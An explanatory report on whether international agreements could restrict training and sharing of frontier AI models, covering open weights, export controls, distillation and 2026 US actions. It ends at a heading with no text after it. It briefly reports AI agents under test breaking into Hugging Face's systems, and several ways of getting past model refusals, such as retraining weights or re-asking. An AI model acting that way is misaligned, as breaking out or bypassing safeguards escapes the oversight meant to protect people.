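# Could an international agreement restrict the development and sharing of AI models?

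## What exactly would an agreement restrict?

An international agreement on AI models would commit governments to rules about which models people in their countries may build and with whom the builders may share them. The debate is mostly about frontier models, those at or near the highest capability at the time. Individual governments already restrict some of this, and an agreement would put several countries under the same rule. It is not obvious what the rule would apply to, because a model takes several forms between the data centre and the user, and a law that covers one form can leave the others unrestricted.

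### How developers make a model and share it

The core of an AI model is a very long list of numbers called *weights*, which set how strongly each unit of an artificial neural network affects the next. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the weights until the network's outputs are close to what the developer wants. The network's design is called its *architecture*. The weights and architecture together make up the whole working model, so anyone who has both can run it without the developer's help.

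The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes how AI models are built in stages. Developers first collect and clean training data, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips process this data for weeks or months, and the model learns general knowledge. In post-training, developers refine the model with smaller datasets and by rewarding good answers, which takes less computing but a lot of human labour. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

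Policymakers often measure an AI project by its *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training the model. A single chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about three thousand years to perform 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), while 100,000 such chips at full speed would need just under twelve days. Real chips rarely run at full speed, so training takes longer. Lawmakers like this measure because training at that scale requires a great many chips, and chips are physical objects that an inspector can count.

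A developer can keep a finished model's weights on its own servers and let people use the model through an app or an API, a paid connection for other software. This is called hosted access, and the model is a *closed model*. The developer can see what users ask for, block some requests, and cut customers off. Alternatively, the developer can put the weights online for anyone to download, run and modify, which makes the model an *open-weight model*. Developers also publish source code, such as their training programs, and research papers about their methods. Neither contains the weights, but both help others build their own models.

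Open-weight models are often called "open source", which usually overstates how open they are. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel point out in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that many "open" releases leave out the training data or the full code, so outsiders can run and alter the model but cannot reproduce it. Other releases fall between open and closed. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), by the US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, describes developers who give the weights only to vetted researchers, or who release a model in stages so that problems have time to show up.

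*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) observes that a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can no longer see what they do with their copies or recall them. Deleting the original file does little to stop the model from spreading. NTIA gives the example of Mixtral 8x7b, which the French company Mistral AI released through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol in which users pass pieces of a file to one another and no single party is in control.

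### Rules on development and rules on sharing

Suppose a company in Country A buys 100,000 chips, assembles a dataset and uses 10^26 operations to train a model named Heron. Heron has a trillion weights, which at one byte each take up a terabyte and fit on an ordinary external drive.

A restriction on development limits who may train what. Country A could forbid training runs above 10^25 operations or require a licence for them, so the law would apply before Heron was trained. A restriction on sharing limits who may publish or export what. The company could train Heron and use it in-house, and the law would apply only when the company wanted to sell access, upload the weights or publish the training method.

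| Part of the Heron project | Rule on development | Rule on sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centre | Applies: the government can cap or license them | Does not apply |
| Training run | Applies: this is where a limit on training compute bites | Does not apply |
| Weights on the company's own servers | Applies only indirectly, by preventing the run that produces them | Applies only if the rule also demands protection against theft |
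| Hosted access | Does not apply | Applies: the government can exclude some users or require a licence |
| Weights for download | Does not apply | Applies: the government can ban the upload or require tests first |
| Training code and research papers | Does not apply | Applies only if the rule is very broad |

An export control is a law that requires a government licence before listed goods, software or technical knowledge go to foreigners. When the listed goods are chips, the control limits the development of models in other countries. It can be mistaken for a rule on sharing because it concerns things that leave the country. If Country A stops selling chips to Country B, a developer in Country B finds it harder to train a competitor to Heron, but Heron's owner can still publish whatever it likes.

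Modifying a published model is also hard to restrict. A stranger who downloads Heron and retrains it slightly, so that it stops refusing dangerous requests, is literally developing a model. But NTIA found that such customisation typically takes far less knowledge, money and computing power than training from scratch, so a limit set at 10^25 operations would never apply to it. To prevent it, Country A would have had to keep the weights offline.

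Actual proposals tend to mix the two kinds of rule. In July 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, rejected a ban on open-weight models and asked for three narrower policies, according to Axios's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). He wanted tighter controls on chips for authoritarian countries, a crackdown on large-scale distillation (training one model on the outputs of a stronger one), and mandatory safety tests for sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The chip and distillation policies would limit what others can develop. The tests could restrict development or just sharing, depending on whether a bad result stops the training or only the release.

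### One country, its allies, or its rivals too

A unilateral rule is one that a government makes alone, for the people and companies within its reach. The US controls of October 2022 on powerful chips and chipmaking equipment were unilateral (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025, *Beyond DeepSeek*). *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes another unilateral rule. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign person use two of its closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide.

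If Country A's allies adopt its rule, Heron's owner can no longer avoid it by moving to one of their countries, and developers there cannot publish an equivalent model either. The rule still doesn't cover the countries that Country A worries about most. A treaty that includes rivals would cover them, but each side would have to let the other check its compliance, because neither will take the other's word. Diplomats call the means of checking *verification*. Allies need it too, but they can rely more on habit and on each other's courts.

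In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues compared the rules of the European Union, the United States, China and the United Kingdom and found very little common ground. They found no shared standard for when a developer may release an advanced model openly, and if one company considered a model too dangerous to publish, another could still release it with hardly any testing.

### Why some people want restrictions and others oppose them

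Much of the demand for restrictions comes from fear of misuse. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but people who have the weights can train the refusals away. *Open-source AI and its implications for international security* (Lopez Conte, 2026) points to growing risks from malicious non-state groups. In the statement Anthropic published in July, Amodei worries particularly about biology. A capable model might help somebody turn a virus into a weapon quickly and with widely available materials, while a defence would take years to organise.

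A model could also do harm without a malicious user. The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The panel was responding to an incident that summer, when AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but did not rule one out. This risk supports limits on development more than limits on sharing. The agents were still in testing when they got out, and Tse and colleagues left loss of control out of their framework for open-weight models because they saw no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse.

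Governments also want to stay ahead of each other. The Washington think tank FDD (2025) argued that export controls on chips and model know-how can delay China's frontier models and give the United States time to deploy its own more widely. This is a poor motive for a treaty, since China would have to sign it and the controls aim to slow China down.

Opponents of restrictions on open weights worry about competition. On 24 July 2026, more than 200 companies and groups, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia, signed Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They argued that open weights let startups and universities build on advanced models without paying frontier prices, and that restrictions would leave a critical technology with a handful of suppliers. They also conceded that developers lose control of weights after release. Axios reported that Amodei agreed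 with them about competition but not with their claim that open models necessarily make AI safer.

Researchers object on more practical grounds that, under a ban on publishing weights, they could do much of their work only inside the companies or with the companies' permission. Tse and colleagues note that some work on how models function internally requires the weights, which an API does not provide. Outsiders with the weights can also check whether a developer's statements about its model are true.

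Many buyers, especially governments outside the United States, worry about depending on AI providers that could cut off their access. Hrant Kostanyan, who works for the AI company Reflection and so has an interest in the matter, wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026) that three providers handle roughly 88% of the AI that US businesses run through APIs. Anthropic's customers learned in June how suddenly hosted access can end. The US government cannot switch off a model that runs on another government's own computers.

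### The pessimistic argument

Suppose a government decides that Heron's weights must stay off the internet. Many people who follow the subject doubt that the government would achieve much by acting alone. Their argument has three premises.

1. **Anyone can copy published weights anywhere.** One upload in one country is enough, and no government can recall the copies.

2. **Several countries can make comparable models.** Meinhardt and colleagues counted more than a dozen Chinese organisations that release powerful models openly, and Mistral does the same in France. Britain's AI Security Institute, whose July 2026 estimate Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, cites, put the leading open-weight models only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities.

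3. **The governments of those countries differ in will and in legal power.** In July 2026 China's leader, Xi Jinping, called on the world to "encourage open source and openness", although Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, stresses that he asked for security and control in the same speech. A US government that wanted to forbid publication might lack the power, because it is unclear, as Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, writes, whether the constitution protects weights as speech.

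4. **Therefore a restriction in one country only delays.** If Country A keeps Heron's weights offline, the people it hoped to stop wait for an equivalent from Country B. NTIA reasoned this way in 2024: unless other capable countries also restrict publication, the risks "will persist regardless of U.S. policy". The essay *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts the best closed models about six months ahead of the best open ones, which would make the wait about half a year.

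## Why would a restriction in one country be bypassed in others?

A *bypass* happens when a restricted model, or one about as capable, becomes available from a country that does not restrict it. Suppose again that Country A forbids the publication of Heron's weights. The people it wants to stop may still get Heron from somebody who has already copied it or who steals it now. A developer in another country may build a substitute, possibly by training it on Heron's answers. Heron's owner may also leave Country A and publish the weights from another country.

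### Getting hold of the same model

If Heron's owner published the weights before the ban, the ban probably comes too late, because copying is quick. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Interconnects' *Kimi K3* (2026), an essay by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert. At half a byte per weight, a common level of compression, the file is about 1.4 terabytes, which rounds up to 1.5 terabytes, or 12 trillion bits. A 1-gigabit internet line carries a billion bits a second, so the download takes 12,000 seconds, or about 3.3 hours. If everyone with a copy sends it to one more person every 3.3 hours, one copy becomes 128 within a day.

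A court would have to find every copy of a published model to undo its publication, and nobody keeps a list of who has copies. Most people who would obey a recall are not the ones the government is worried about.

Even if Heron's owner never publishes it, someone could still steal or leak it. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its model LLaMA only to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted them on BitTorrent. Good security does more against a thief than a ban on publication, because a thief is already breaking the law. If Heron's owner limits outgoing traffic from the servers that hold the weights to 1 megabit a second, copying Heron's one terabyte out would take three months. A foreign intelligence service that stole the weights might well keep them secret, which would give a rival government access to Heron without making it public.

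### Building an equivalent

Developers abroad do not need Heron's weights if they can train an equally good model. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives two examples of how quickly this can happen. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release and with little public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering, several other companies followed within months. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company DeepSeek used 4 × 10^24 operations for its version, R1, and guesses that o1 took about ten times as many.

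Knowing that something works helps developers in other countries a great deal. Ideas also spread when researchers gossip, change employers and read each other's papers. Lambert traces one design used in Kimi K3 to an idea that academics published in late 2024, less than two years earlier.

Epoch AI nevertheless doubts that borrowed ideas can make up for a tenfold disadvantage in computing power. Even a developer who understood all of Heron's innovations on the day of its release would need perhaps three months for a new training run, and Heron's owner would have made further progress by then. That is a good reason to expect the leader to stay ahead, but it gives Country A less protection against a bypass, which only requires somebody to reach the fixed level Heron had when Country A restricted it.

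Two groups can also reach the same result independently, even if one keeps it secret. In the early 1970s James Ellis, Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson, who worked for the British intelligence agency GCHQ, discovered public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate secretly without first agreeing on a secret key. GCHQ kept their work classified until 1997, but the American researchers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman independently published the central idea in 1976, just a few years after the British discovery. Developing a mathematical idea takes far less equipment than training a frontier model, so this is only weak evidence that AI developers in one country would reproduce what another country withheld.

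### Training on the restricted model's answers

Distillation gives a follower some of the benefit of Heron without its weights. The follower sends Heron a very large number of questions through its API, saves the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. Epoch AI reports that about four billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1. At an illustrative price of $25 per million tokens, these would cost $100,000, a tiny fraction of what a leading system costs to build.

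The student model usually performs worse than its teacher, especially if it is small. R1, which uses 37 billion weights at a time, scored 71.5% on GPQA, a test of hard science questions. A student with 32 billion weights scored 62.1%, one with 7 billion scored 49.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. The gap was much smaller on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, where the student with 7 billion weights scored 92.8% and R1 scored 97.3%. Narrow skills seem to survive distillation better than broad knowledge, which is a problem if the government is worried about one narrow skill.

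Epoch AI's weak guess is that distillation cuts the computing power a follower needs by several times, though probably less than tenfold. The follower still has to do a lot of trial-and-error training to get good reasoning. Interconnects goes further, saying that distillation helped Kimi K3 to "a relatively small degree" at most, despite American accusations that Chinese companies depend on it. If that is right, a country that prevented distillation would slow its followers but not stop them.

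A ban on publishing weights would not prevent distillation, because the follower only needs hosted access. Heron's owner could reserve the model for itself or trusted customers, but it would then lose most of the income that paid for the training.

### Moving to another country

A developer that dislikes Country A's rule can also move. Its data centres have to stay, but it can rent computing power abroad, and its staff can relocate. Epoch AI mentions researchers who have gone from OpenAI to Mistral in France. However, a restriction would have to be very burdensome to make researchers leave. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there, and junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living.

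Websites that host model files can easily move to another country, because they need only servers and an internet connection. Someone who wants to upload a model can choose a site in a country that allows it. A country that restricts sharing can prosecute its own citizens for uploading models to such sites, if it can identify them, but it has little power over foreigners who upload foreign models there.

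### How much time a restriction buys

A simple model makes the pessimistic argument more exact. Suppose the leading developer is in Country A, and its rivals in Countries B, C and D are 5, 9 and 14 months behind. If all of them would publish when free to do so, a restriction buys the time until the nearest unrestricted developer catches up:

*delay = the smallest lag among the developers who remain free to publish*

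| Countries with the restriction | Who publishes first | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| A | B's developer | 5 months |
| A and B | C's developer | 9 months |
| A, B and C | D's developer | 14 months |
| A, C and D | B's developer | 5 months |

In the last row, countries C and D have accepted a restriction and gained nothing by it, because B, the closest follower, is still outside the agreement. An agreement that leaves out the closest follower is no more effective than a unilateral rule, however many other countries sign.

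The model leaves out factors that could lengthen or shorten the delay. If B's developer prefers to keep its models closed, the public has to wait for a model from C. If Heron's owner cuts off foreign customers, the followers can no longer distil Heron and may take longer. A successful theft could reduce the delay to days.

### How far behind the followers are

The real lag between open-weight and closed models is hard to measure because someone has to decide when two models are equally good. To make this judgment for hacking ability, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested open-weight models and then looked for the older closed model with the most similar results. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) describes this method, which AISI used to estimate a lag of four to seven months.

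On 70 short tasks, such as finding weaknesses in software, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai matched Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. AISI also tested the models on simulated computer networks. Taking over one of these, a company network of about 20 machines, requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far on this network as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks, and the networks have no active defenders. In 2025, most of the gaps AISI measured were six to ten months.

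Epoch AI used a broader test, an index that combined many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date when the best closed model was not clearly better. The average gap was four months, or six if the open model had to score higher than the closed one. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* applied a similar index to hacking alone.

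Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used data on the length of tasks that models can complete, measured in human working time. That length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so Mozilla's estimated lag of 4.4 months means that the leading closed model can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the leading open one can. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) took open-weight models' scores on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and counted the days since a publicly available closed model first reached each score.

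| Estimate | What it measures | Lag of the best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Many benchmarks combined | 4 months on average (6 on the stricter rule) |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Many benchmarks combined | 93 days |

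These numbers agree better than one might expect, but they may be too low. Epoch AI warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones. The leading companies also hold back some of their best models. The lag depends on the day it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model.

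Even when the lag in months is steady, the difference in ability can also be large. In spring 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and it was unclear whether open-weight models would follow. By December they partly had. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the Chinese model matched a closed model from June 2026 on three new simulated networks, about five months after that model's release. AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held".

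Raschka also separates the best open-weight model overall, which is Chinese, from the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, which was 177 days behind. His numbers, used in the delay model, imply that a United States ban on American open-weight models on 3 December 2026 would not have changed which downloadable model was the best in the world. A ban by China alone would have increased the lag from about three months to about six, because Ergo would then have been the best. A ban by both would have left only models from the rest of the world.

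### Why more countries would have to join over time

The delay model treats the list of rivals as fixed, but it grows as training becomes cheaper. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale of capability and modelled it as

*capability = k × log(training compute) + b*

Here *k* measures how much extra computing power helps, and *b* is the quality of the training methods. When *b* rises, a developer can reach the same capability with less computing power. Among frontier models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The estimate of *k* is 0.168, an average from comparing models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama models. Models in the same generation shared a training recipe. The computing power needed for a given capability therefore falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

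If costs fall at the same rate, a training run that costs $100 million today will cost about $17 million in a year and under $3 million in two. Few organisations can spend $100 million on one model, but a university with a generous donor could spend $3 million. A limit on training compute also becomes less effective over time. Heron took 10^26 operations to train, and after about 15 months a developer could train an equally capable model with fewer than 10^25, which is below the limit that Country A was originally considering.

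The factor of six is very uncertain. Depending on which Llama generation they used, Ho and colleagues got anything from no improvement to a fiftyfold fall each year. Developers also need computing power for more than the final training run. Epoch AI found that the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai) use much more of it on experiments. So it will probably take longer than the factor of six implies before a developer with $3 million can build such a model. But unless the true factor is close to one, an agreement that covers every capable country today will not do so for long, and its members would have to keep recruiting countries or lowering the limit.

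### Is a delay of a few months worth having?

A restriction that will eventually fail can still be useful if people use the delay to prepare. AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as preparation time for defenders, who can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have similar models. Lambert, who opposes heavy regulation of open weights, agrees that the lag is a "natural buffer". But he expects a ban to delay open models only slightly, and fears it would lead people to think they no longer need to prepare.

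Whether a few months are enough depends on how quickly defenders can act. Programmers can often correct a flaw in days, but the correction has to reach everyone who uses the software. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) gave the open-weight model GLM 5.3 Firefox security fixes that were already public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A fix shows attackers where the flaw was, so defenders who use their head start to publish many fixes also help attackers find many flaws.

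The autumn of 2026 was a partial test of how much a short delay helps. After a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures known as "Black October", Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, noted reports that emergency responders were under strain. He thought this looked like the system working, but that the rise in discovered flaws would take a long time to level off. A five-month delay may be enough for one urgent repair but far too short for the whole backlog. The case for a short delay is weaker still for biological weapons, if Amodei is right that a defence would take years to organise.

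*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued prematurely in June that open-weight models had already made it pointless to limit access to closed ones. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for hacking when it came out but "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models.

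The need for hardware, another objection to the pessimistic argument, limits how many copies of a model an attacker can run at once more than it limits who can run one. Kimi K3's 1.4 terabytes would fill at least 18 specialised chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, which is more than most hobbyists have, but attackers can rent them. AISI calculated that, at list prices, one of its long simulated attacks cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. Hedlin notes that some open-weight models are also small enough to run on a personal device, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models for consumer hardware match the frontier within a year or less.

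Governments can still regulate companies that host models for rent, because these companies have addresses and bank accounts. Country A could require them to identify customers, block dangerous requests and report suspicious ones. The companies would have to add their own filters, because the refusals built into the models are weak. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

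Such a rule would probably stop many careless or unskilled people, but it would not reach customers of foreign hosts or criminal groups with their own servers. If Country A went further and made its hosts drop all foreign open-weight models, attackers abroad could still use those models to probe Country A's systems, while its own defenders would have only models that refuse some cybersecurity work. Lambert raises the same concern about American restrictions.

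## What happened when the United States tried to control AI models alone?

The United States has put AI models under export control twice. In January 2025 it issued a general rule, which it withdrew two days before companies had to comply. In June 2026 it restricted a single company by letter, then lifted the restriction after 18 days. About two weeks later, a Chinese company announced a model close in capability to the best American models, and it published the weights before the end of July.

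### A general rule for closed models

On 13 January 2025, a week before Joe Biden left office, his administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls on commercial technology, wrote the rule. Most of it concerned chips, but it also contained the first American export control on model weights. In the rule's text, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), BIS warned that advanced models could help people without expert training make chemical or biological weapons, and could support powerful cyberattacks and mass surveillance.

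Exporters look up their product's code on BIS's list of controlled items to find out whether they need a licence. The new code for model weights was 4E091. BIS set the threshold at 10^26 training operations and limited the control to closed models, according to its press release, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025). Fine-tuning and other later training counted towards the threshold, according to a summary by the law firm WilmerHale, *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025), so a developer could not stay under it by training in stages.

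In principle, a company needed a licence to send such weights anywhere in the world. King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025) lists 18 allies and partners, including Germany and Japan, whose companies could receive the weights without a licence if they stored them securely. BIS would normally refuse licences to send weights to companies from other countries. The rule also covered weights that foreign developers trained abroad, if they used advanced chips made with American technology.

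Open-weight models were exempt. Under an existing *published exclusion*, US export regulations do not cover software or information that is available to the public. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* gives this as the reason 4E091 left out open weights. If Heron's owner had been an American company, it would have needed a licence to send the weights to one customer in India, and BIS would probably have refused. But the company could have put the same weights on the internet for everybody without a licence.

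BIS also had a policy reason for the exemption. The rule, as quoted in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, says that the economic and social benefits of letting developers publish weights without a licence "currently outweigh the risks". The word "currently" left BIS room to change its mind. The exemption made little difference in January 2025, when King & Spalding knew of no open-weight model above 10^26 operations. Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that no existing closed model met the threshold either, so the control did not yet apply to anything.

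The threshold could also rise. BIS exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than the largest published one, reasoning that nobody with bad intentions would bother to steal a closed model if a more powerful one was free. Suppose Heron, trained with 10^26 operations, is on the list, and a foreign developer publishes a model trained with twice as many. Heron's owner would no longer need a licence. BIS therefore expected bypasses and allowed for them in the rule, so the scope of an American control would have depended partly on what foreign developers published.

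But BIS measured a model's power by the number of operations used to train it. If a foreign developer with better training methods had published a model that outperformed Heron with half as many operations, the controls would still have applied to Heron, even though anyone could download a better model.

The Trump administration withdrew the rule on 13 May 2025. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), BIS said the rule's burdensome requirements would have stifled American innovation, and that putting dozens of countries in a second tier would have damaged relations with them. It told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement. Lawyers at ArentFox Schiff had predicted in January that an administration full of "China hawks" would not reverse course on AI export controls soon. Companies never had to comply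 with the rule, so we can't tell from it whether a licence requirement would have kept closed weights from spreading.

### The letter to Anthropic

The second attempt, much narrower, was a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick dated 12 June 2026. It required a licence before any foreign person could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5, and it led Anthropic to switch both off worldwide. The regulations define a foreign person as someone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, and the letter applied to such people wherever they were, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and it announced the shutdown the same day.

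Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS tell one company, in confidence, that it needs a licence for a particular transaction. BIS does not have to publish a rule first or apply the same requirement to the company's competitors. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an American company had reportedly warned senior officials that researchers could get past the models' safeguards and use their full hacking abilities.

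Anthropic disputed the danger. It said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the technique found a few minor, known vulnerabilities, and Anthropic said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but if it was right, the government had restricted one American company while another kept selling the same ability. Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to block unsafe models, but it wanted facts it could examine and a law with a transparent process.

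Lutnick cited two legal provisions. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the government place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other is a regulation against helping military intelligence services in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown's lawyers thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave some factual basis for worrying about those services, but they knew of no precedent for applying the regulation to every foreign person. There is a practical argument for the wide scope, since an intelligence service could open an account through a front company in Canada, but the letter covered every country, while the regulation names specific ones.

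### Is answering a prompt an export?

The letter also depended on a broad reading of the word "export". Sending a file of weights from California to Brazil is an export in the ordinary sense. US law also covers the *deemed export*, in which a company in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person there. The law treats this as an export to that person's home country, so giving Heron's weights to a Brazilian engineer in a San Francisco office is legally an export to Brazil.

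Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* accepts that giving someone a model's weights is probably a release of technology. The dispute is about ordinary users, who type a question and get an answer. They never see the weights, architecture or source code, so it is hard to say what technology Anthropic has released to them.

BIS's past positions are awkward for the government. In 2016, BIS said that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Mayer Brown points to three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export if the user received no technology or source code. Companies had relied on these opinions for years. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS authority over remote access. The bill would be largely unnecessary if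 BIS already had that authority.

The government's best reply is that access does give away some of the technology, because of distillation. The *Harvard Law Review* essay responds by comparing chatbot answers to object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. Object code is translated from source code, which programmers write and people can read. A skilled engineer can, with difficulty, partly reconstruct the source code from the object code, yet the regulations expressly exclude object code from deemed exports. It would be odd to exclude object code but include chatbot answers, from which a follower recovers even less of the original.

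Another theory avoids this problem by treating individual answers as the export. The regulations cover information needed to develop or produce controlled items, and an article in Just Security argues that a detailed plan for a missile guidance system is as dangerous in a chat window as in a leaked document. The article cites tests by the Law Reform Institute, a think tank, as confirmation that the concern is not just hypothetical. This theory fits the existing law better, but it would support a much smaller restriction, covering only answers about items the government already controls. Lutnick's letter named the models but didn't name any such items.

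The *Harvard Law Review* essay suggests that Anthropic might also have invoked the published exclusion, because it covers widely disseminated software. That argument seems weak, because Anthropic had never released the model's weights.

On 23 June an Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, sued the government in the federal district court in Washington. The company had used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada. It asked the court to cancel the order, arguing mainly that the Commerce Department had exceeded the powers Congress gave it. It also argued that Fable's answers were "informational materials", which a separate law on sanctions protects from government control. The department lifted the restriction a week after the company sued.

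### How the restriction ended

The government retreated in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption also covered the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. Fable 5 remained unavailable. On the same day OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would release its GPT-5.6 models first to a small group of partners whose names it had given to the government. OpenAI had received no order, but after seeing what happened to Anthropic, it presumably took a request from the Commerce Department more seriously than it would have in May.

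On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models. In *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Sobhan (2026) writes that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. The government had therefore obtained commitments about future models, although no statute required Anthropic to make them.

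In *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, Cody (2026) interprets the reversal as a sign that the restriction was hard to sustain while similar capabilities were available elsewhere. The timing seems to fit, since Lawfare reported that Z.ai released the open-weight GLM-5.2 the day after the letter and advertised that any company could download it and run it without regard to borders. However, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was clearly weaker at hacking than the best closed American models, so it could replace Fable for some customers but was a poor substitute for an attacker who wanted Mythos. The department had other reasons to reverse its decision, including Anthropic's concessions, the lawsuit and customers' anger. Some European lawmakers were calling the American power to cut off access a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to have its own AI.

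### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and published its weights on 27 July. Caixin Global reported that K3 ranked third on Artificial Analysis's index, behind Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios's *China just erased America's AI lead* reported that K3 beat both models on tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that visitors see). Arena's broader ranking of text answers also placed K3 ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, and K3 cost 40% less to use.

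The Axios headline went too far, since K3 was third on the general index and later estimates still put the best open-weight models several months behind. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) more carefully places K3 within one generation of the American frontier. K3 still surprised people, because in April CAISI had judged DeepSeek's newest model to be about eight months behind.

American restrictions did not drive China to publish K3. Moonshot announced the model 34 days after Lutnick's letter, which is too little time to design, train and test a model of that size. Moonshot must have been working on K3 well before June, and would presumably have released it without the letter. The release is better evidence of the limits of American law. The Commerce Department could shut off Anthropic's best models in an evening, but it had no comparable way to stop a company in Beijing from publishing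 a model.

The Diffusion Rule would not have helped. Under it, the United States claimed authority over some foreign models, but K3 would have been exempt as soon as Moonshot published it. If K3 took more than 10^26 operations to train, its publication would also have exempted every closed American model trained with fewer operations than K3.

### Did Moonshot copy Fable?

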